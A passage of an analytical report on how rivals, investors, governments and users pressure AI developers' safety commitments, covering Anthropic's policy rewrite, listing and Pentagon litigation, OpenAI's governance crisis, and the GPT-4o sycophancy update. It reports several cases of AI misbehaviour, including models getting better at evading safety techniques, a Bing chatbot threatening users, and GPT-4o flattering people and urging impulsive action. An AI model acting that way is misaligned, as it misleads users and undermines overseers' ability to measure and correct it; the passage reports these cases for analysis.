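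They became more positive on closer reading because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, they had never thought it likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The last reason is more persuasive about honesty than about safety, because a promise that a company will probably break can still make it hesitate.

Anthropic rewrote its promise openly and gave reasons, so the change was not decoupling. But its main reason was competition, which made the company less likely to keep the promise as originally worded.

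### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Other developers had made their safeguards depend on what rivals do before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

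Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did too. Meta's framework from the same month counted a danger only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" it, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

OpenAI's policy starts with strong safeguards and lets the company lower them, as Anthropic's did before 2026. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to do more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's arrangement seems safer as written, because the company has to announce and justify each reduction. Under all four policies, though, if one company released a dangerous model without safeguards, the other developers would have grounds to do less, and each reduction would strengthen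 the next company's case.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion, more than any previous listing. The usual worry about such a listing is that shareholders will demand growth at the expense of safety.

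Shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might make some investors value the shares less.

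Anthropic's spending plans may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do, since the founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders but not from the company's bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the listing. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. The payments are spread over time, and Anthropic may be able to renegotiate some of them. If it can't, it has to grow very quickly or raise far more money.

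Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages on threats to the business in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. These threats included its dispute with the Pentagon. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they share human aims might decline. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, the company added, much as Askell and colleagues had feared in 2019.

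These warnings reveal little about how Anthropic will behave. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

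People who know Anthropic disagree about whether its culture can survive these pressures. The company has grown from a group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that three former employees and two others familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety.

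The accounts of five unnamed or former insiders are not conclusive, and the struggles they described began before the listing. Rapid hiring could dilute a company's culture even if it had no investors.

### A delay that investors seemed to like

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned with human intentions and values. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

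Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The rise counts against the view that public investors always punish restraint, but it is only one morning's price. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that six weeks was too short to matter. Some may have bought because of rumours that weekend, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

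The reason for the delay is also open to dispute. Amodei said that it was proactive and that no incident had triggered it. But more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic needs the approval of many of its critics because it recruits from the same community. In this case, pressure may therefore have helped a company keep to its goals.

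Anthropic was now slowing down alone, although nine months earlier it had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible, because a six-week slowdown would set the company back much less than an open-ended pause, and since April the RSP had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

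Amodei proposed that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of what it would like the law to require of everyone. Some of the gap could reflect caution about an untested rule, but fear of falling behind is the obvious explanation for most of it.

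Amodei also offered evidence for a race to the top. According to Amodei, many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This kind of competition is plausible, since job candidates are probably better judges of safety than ordinary customers. But the evidence comes from private conversations and favours Amodei's own strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in. Mowshowitz's larger objection was that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

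### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4

A partner can also break a commitment without asking the design team to do anything. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor and main supplier of computing power, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

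Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 about a test that Microsoft had run in Bing. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that the test was a small one using an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand. This is among the better-supported facts on the subject because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest.

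OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, so Microsoft's test took place while OpenAI was still working on the model's safety. In February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's release, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Microsoft says a predecessor of the safety board had approved this launch.

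Competition with Google may explain the hurry, but nobody has published a message or schedule that would confirm this or rule it out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the launch that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". That remark came after the Indian test and was about a different decision. Another possible explanation is that the people running the test didn't realise it needed approval, since search companies constantly try out changes on small groups of users.

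### OpenAI's board and its investors

The missed review also contributed to a larger conflict. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of it from an employee after a long board meeting in which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' profits. On paper, the non-profit's board had full control of this company, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

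On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

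The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers. Resource dependence theory would predict this outcome. It is much less clear that the board was defending safety. Frimpong links the crisis to disagreements about OpenAI's direction and the push for faster progress. But a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

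Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the issues of trust and safety were connected. Employees may also have had reasons besides money to support Altman, since the board had removed a popular leader and would not explain why.

Investors' demands are easier to document in OpenAI's later restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. Under a later deal, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI said that investors providing such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In December 2024 it proposed that its non-profit hold shares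 in the company but no longer control it.

Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who helped to preserve the non-profit's control. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep that control. The restructuring completed in October gave investors much of what they wanted by removing the cap on their profits. It also gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the company's directors.

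The demand, the penalty and the deadline all existed before OpenAI changed its structure, which is unusually good evidence that they caused the change. That doesn't prove the pressure worked against OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity, because the structure was only a means to that goal. OpenAI argued that the mission needed the money, and nobody can observe what it would have achieved with less money and its old structure.

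### Frimpong's four companies

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to see whether such cases have common features. Using public documents, Frimpong examined each company's ethics structures, how much authority they had, signs of competitive pressure, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the result. Frimpong proposes five mechanisms that can weaken ethical oversight. Three are familiar causes of ethics suppression: reviewers without authority, too little time and scattered responsibility. Frimpong adds strategic prioritisation, in which managers put speed and market position first, and institutional visibility without operational authority, in which a company advertises its ethics work but gives it little influence on decisions.

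Frimpong found scattered responsibility mainly at Google, where the engineering, legal, policy, product and research departments shared oversight of ethics. At OpenAI, the urgency to release products left fewer opportunities for caution or dissent. Meta's oversight tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Ethics staff described closely matching shortages of authority and time in interviews with Ali and colleagues and with Ahlawat and colleagues, which makes the evidence of these shortages more believable than documents alone would.

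Visibility without authority is a weaker idea because it nearly repeats the definition of ethics suppression and so cannot explain it. The best-known events in the Google case are the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which Frimpong describes as dismissals. They took place in December 2020 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT started the rush to release generative AI. That rush therefore cannot have caused them, though other competition may have mattered at Google at the time.

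Microsoft is the most revealing case for the theory because Frimpong found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, but still concluded that the company's well-developed oversight was at risk. If both public quarrels and their absence count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A better test would include a company that faced the same competition and let its ethics reviewers delay an important product.

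### Working out causes from single cases

OpenAI's 2023 crisis shows that a board with full legal authority can't always enforce its decisions, and Anthropic's delay shows that a newly listed company can slow down for safety. Neither case shows how common such events are, because companies that quietly keep their promises rarely make the news, and those that quietly break them may not either.

Cases can also help rule out explanations, mainly through dates, since a demand cannot have caused a decision that came before it. A written condition, such as the terms of OpenAI's funding, is better evidence than a motive a company announces afterwards, because companies choose explanations that suit them. A company that says its rivals left it no choice may be telling the truth, but the claim is also convenient if it wants to move faster anyway.

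Anthropic's decision about when to resume training may soon provide a better test than its February rewrite. The company has said it could extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. Its own explanation will look stronger if it resumes only after publishing evidence of that progress. If it resumes with the work unfinished, a few days after a rival releases a better model, competition will be the most likely reason.

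## Documented cases of governments and politicians

A government can be an AI company's customer, regulator and critic at the same time. As a customer, it can ask for a product without certain safeguards and buy elsewhere if the company refuses. As a regulator, it can forbid or require things even if it buys nothing. Officials can also threaten a company in public, which may scare off other customers even if the officials never act.

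Officials can also use permits and export licences to put pressure on companies. AI companies need planning permission and power connections for data centres, and chipmakers need licences to sell their best chips to some countries. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government had restricted these sales to protect national security, and taking a share of the revenue does not serve that purpose.

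Appeals to national rivalry are harder to classify. A politician's claim that China must not win the AI race is an argument, and it becomes pressure only if a contract, a law or a threat backs it. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Google also stood to gain military contracts, so national rivalry was probably not its only reason.

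### What Anthropic refused

The best-documented dispute between a government and an AI company began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The department is commonly called the Pentagon, and the Trump administration calls it the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024.

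That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary of the later court case, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for either use. Amodei also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can buy records of people's movements without a warrant and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

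The restrictions that Anthropic gave up have received much less attention than the two it kept. In Oliver's scheme, the company compromised first and defied later. If some of the abandoned restrictions expressed stated ethical goals, the Pentagon's buying power may have had its largest effect on them, before the public knew of any dispute.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told it to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A Pentagon official wrote that the episode raised doubts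 about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it.

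Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors, suppliers and partners to stop all commercial activity with the company. No American company had received the designation before.

Hours later, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. But the wording OpenAI released allowed use for all lawful purposes, and it barred the models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman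 admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic.

A limit tied to existing policy weakens if the Pentagon changes that policy. OpenAI replied that it had better protection than a contract clause, because it would run the models on its own cloud systems with its own safeguards and staff. That could be true, but outsiders could see only extracts from the contract.

OpenAI's deal also gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise with Anthropic. As in the two-firm model, the more careful company lost business to its rival, although Anthropic's punishment went well beyond lost business.

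### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the newer one.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. In her view, officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

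Lin's most persuasive evidence was that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. This is a good reason to be cautious about any AI supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

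The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. Lin had already written in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### The Washington court disagrees

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives the government's case in its strongest form: Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, Claude had more than once refused requests from government users, and after the dispute over the overseas operation, the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed.

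Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. They also accepted that Hegseth could break with the company completely without examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

The decision depended on a definition in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so openly training a model to refuse certain tasks could count. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the list described deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces its own terms.

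Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a law about sabotage. The majority's reading would also make it hard to find an AI supplier that doesn't count as a risk, because all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes similar complaints, but CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

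The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government on national security, and Lin considered evidence from outside the government's official record. The difference in motive matters less for Anthropic's stated goals than it does in law, because either way Hegseth penalized the company for keeping a published commitment. He announced the demand, the deadline and the penalty in advance, then imposed the penalty on the day of the deadline.

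Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older and narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*), and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. They warned in a brief that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still undecided in November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

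The government said it would appeal Lin's August ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Its earlier appeal against her March order was still open in October. In September, without waiting for either court to finish, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

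### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

A customer punishes a company, rather than just refusing to buy from it, when it takes away things the company would have received from others. Suppose the companion chatbot firm rejects the ministry's demand for users' conversations. The ministry could decide not to buy the bot for its clinics, which would withhold only its own money. Telling every company that supplies the clinics to stop dealing with the firm would be punishment.

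The Pentagon's lawful options and its actual measures covered this whole range.

| Government action | What it restricted | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a rival's model | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | Lin said the Pentagon was free to do this |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
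| Designation under the older law | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| The president's directive | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Lin struck it down |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between Anthropic and the military's contractors, suppliers and partners | Lin struck it down |

The second row is the difficult one. A buyer can reasonably care what its contractors build into its systems, so banning Claude from a contractor's targeting software is close to a refusal to buy, but that reasoning makes it very hard to justify banning the same contractor from using Claude for payroll. The exclusion also comes with a label that Anthropic's lawyer said the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He told the judges that the government could decline to buy the model without a declaration that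 damages the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but they could easily have exceeded the value of the Pentagon contract.

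Refusing to buy is still pressure, and it can be counterproductive. If every large customer avoided models with safety restrictions, developers would have a strong reason to remove the restrictions, and no court would object. Punishing a company also warns others that were not part of the dispute. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The case may therefore do its clearest damage by discouraging other companies from making similar promises, though this would leave almost no evidence.

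### Whether a company should have a say

The courts did not have to decide whether a private company should influence how an elected government uses AI in war. There is a strong argument that it should not, since voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If every supplier could attach its own moral conditions, an army's conduct would depend on the opinions of whoever made its equipment, and another supplier might refuse to help defend an ally. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, calling the April decision in the government's favour "a resounding victory for military readiness". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

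This argument supports an elected government's authority over its own conduct. It is a weaker reason for forcing a company to take part, and no reason for cutting off the company's other customers. Hegseth, not Congress, had decided that suppliers must accept all lawful uses, and some legislators disagreed with him. According to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would have stopped the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

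Anthropic's two restrictions are also not equally easy to defend. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely that Claude was not reliable enough, and a manufacturer usually knows the faults of its product better than the buyer. The restriction could still be a mistake, because defences against missiles or drones may have to react faster than a person can. Anthropic has no special expertise on how much surveillance Americans should accept, and elected legislators have a much better claim to decide. But democratic authority depends on people being able to criticise and replace their government, which becomes harder if the government is watching them. The argument for deferring to elected officials is therefore weakest when officials ask for tools of mass surveillance.

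### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truth-seeking, which means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate what private customers use, and it does not require any company to sell to the government.

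Both principles resemble goals that AI companies had already set. One of the order's examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. This appears to refer to Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse images of Second World War German soldiers. Google apologised and said the feature had missed the mark. A customer who objected to such images was therefore asking Google to meet its own standard.

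The order is more troubling for a company that has promised to reduce stereotypes or treat demographic groups equally. It names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the political right, so developers can infer which mistakes officials are likely to look for. An agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke the order's principles can charge the vendor for removing the model. A cautious developer might weaken its fairness work, even where that work made answers more accurate. Because training a separate model for the government is expensive, ordinary users could get the same changes.

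Companies can satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by publishing the instructions they give a model. This limits the danger and may help users. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic published one in November, but both companies had worked on the problem before the order, so the dates do not show that the order changed anything. Better evidence would come from asking models from before and after the order the same questions about race and sex, together with records of what developers told their staff.

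The argument from democratic authority works well as long as agencies only decide which models to buy, because taxpayers pay for these models and their elected government has to choose one on some basis. But a later administration could use the same power to demand the opposite slant, and a company that adjusted its model after every election would have trouble claiming that honesty was its goal.

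### China's rules on what AI may say

China controls the content of generative AI by setting conditions on which services may operate. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine national unity or encourage people to overthrow the socialist system. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

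A 2024 technical standard describes how to test which questions a model refuses. Developers compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also compile at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Developers therefore have to train the model to distinguish the political questions the state allows from those it doesn't, because a model that refused all of them would fail the second test.

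The ethical goals in these rules are mainly those of the Chinese state, though some are widely shared. The Measures also forbid discrimination, protect personal information and require providers to make their output more accurate. In December 2025 regulators proposed that companies offering human-like chatbots should step in when users show signs of dependence, the harm that the companion firm promised to prevent.

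China's requirement for accuracy conflicts with its political rules whenever the truth embarrasses the government. In early 2025, reporters found that the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If a developer has promised honest answers, the political rules push it to break that promise. As with the ministry's demand for conversations, the test does not cover a developer that made no such promise, and China's government can stop companies from making one.

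The argument from democratic authority gives China's government little support, because the government does not face competitive elections and the rules restrict the discussion people would need to judge it. The government can still claim to know its society's values better than a technology company does, and many Chinese users may agree. The argument supports the American order better, although a government's right to choose its own software does not make its idea of neutrality correct.

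### California makes companies publish and keep their policies

Governments can also make a safety commitment easier to keep. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and not make materially false statements about how they manage these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

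Several of these companies already published such plans voluntarily. The law gives them and their rivals a stronger reason to follow their plans, which reduces the disadvantage of being careful alone. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, arguing that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. The law also gives safety staff a legal requirement to cite, which was the most effective argument for the ethics workers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed.

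SB 53 has more democratic legitimacy than Hegseth's ultimatum because an elected legislature debated it in public and applied it to every large developer. It would not have helped Anthropic much against the Pentagon, since it deals with catastrophic risks, not customers' demands.

The law largely lets each company decide what its plan says. A developer can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. A company that expects strict enforcement may also promise less from the start. The fines are too small to affect that decision much, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a company of that size, the stronger deterrent is probably the risk that the attorney general will prove in court that it broke its published plan.

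## Documented cases of pressure from users

Users rarely threaten a company as openly as Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and most never contact it. They click a thumbs-up, come back the next day or cancel a subscription. One person's choice makes no difference to a company as large as OpenAI, but the company counts these choices, uses the totals to compare versions of its product, and sets targets for them. Users' preferences can therefore change a product without anyone demanding it.

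### How clicks become targets

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial because OpenAI had previously cared about how impressive its demonstrations were, not how many people used them. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, for which *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

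OpenAI also trained its models on users' choices. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024 to August 2025, owed much of its popularity to training on these preferences, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the preferences for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

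Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the *Times* that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but people also return to habits they wish they could break, and a count of visits doesn't separate the two.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o that went against this guidance. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly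 differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI first explained the mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

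Williams and colleagues had produced a similar effect with simulated users in 2024. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how the model behaved with only the new score removed. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

Before release, OpenAI's prepared tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said this one felt slightly off.

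Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees said Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a discussion channel about the sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account makes the decision harder to excuse.

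OpenAI admits that it released the update because the trial users liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". Much like the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, the testers could report a concern but not stop a launch, and they had only an impression to set against a favourable number. Nobody had forced OpenAI to give the number more weight, and the company acknowledged that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

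### Withdrawal and new rules

Although users' approval had helped cause the fault in the update, users began complaining as soon as it was released, and their complaints helped get it corrected within days. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

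In response to the complaints, OpenAI removed the flattery that people found ridiculous, but a milder kind stayed in the product. OpenAI said that the restored version was more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version, from March, was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

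OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of each update. The most important change was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings were good. Previously, OpenAI had used many tests of misbehaviour mainly to track progress. It did not say who would have the authority to block a release, or how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to justify blocking one.

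### The protest over GPT-4o

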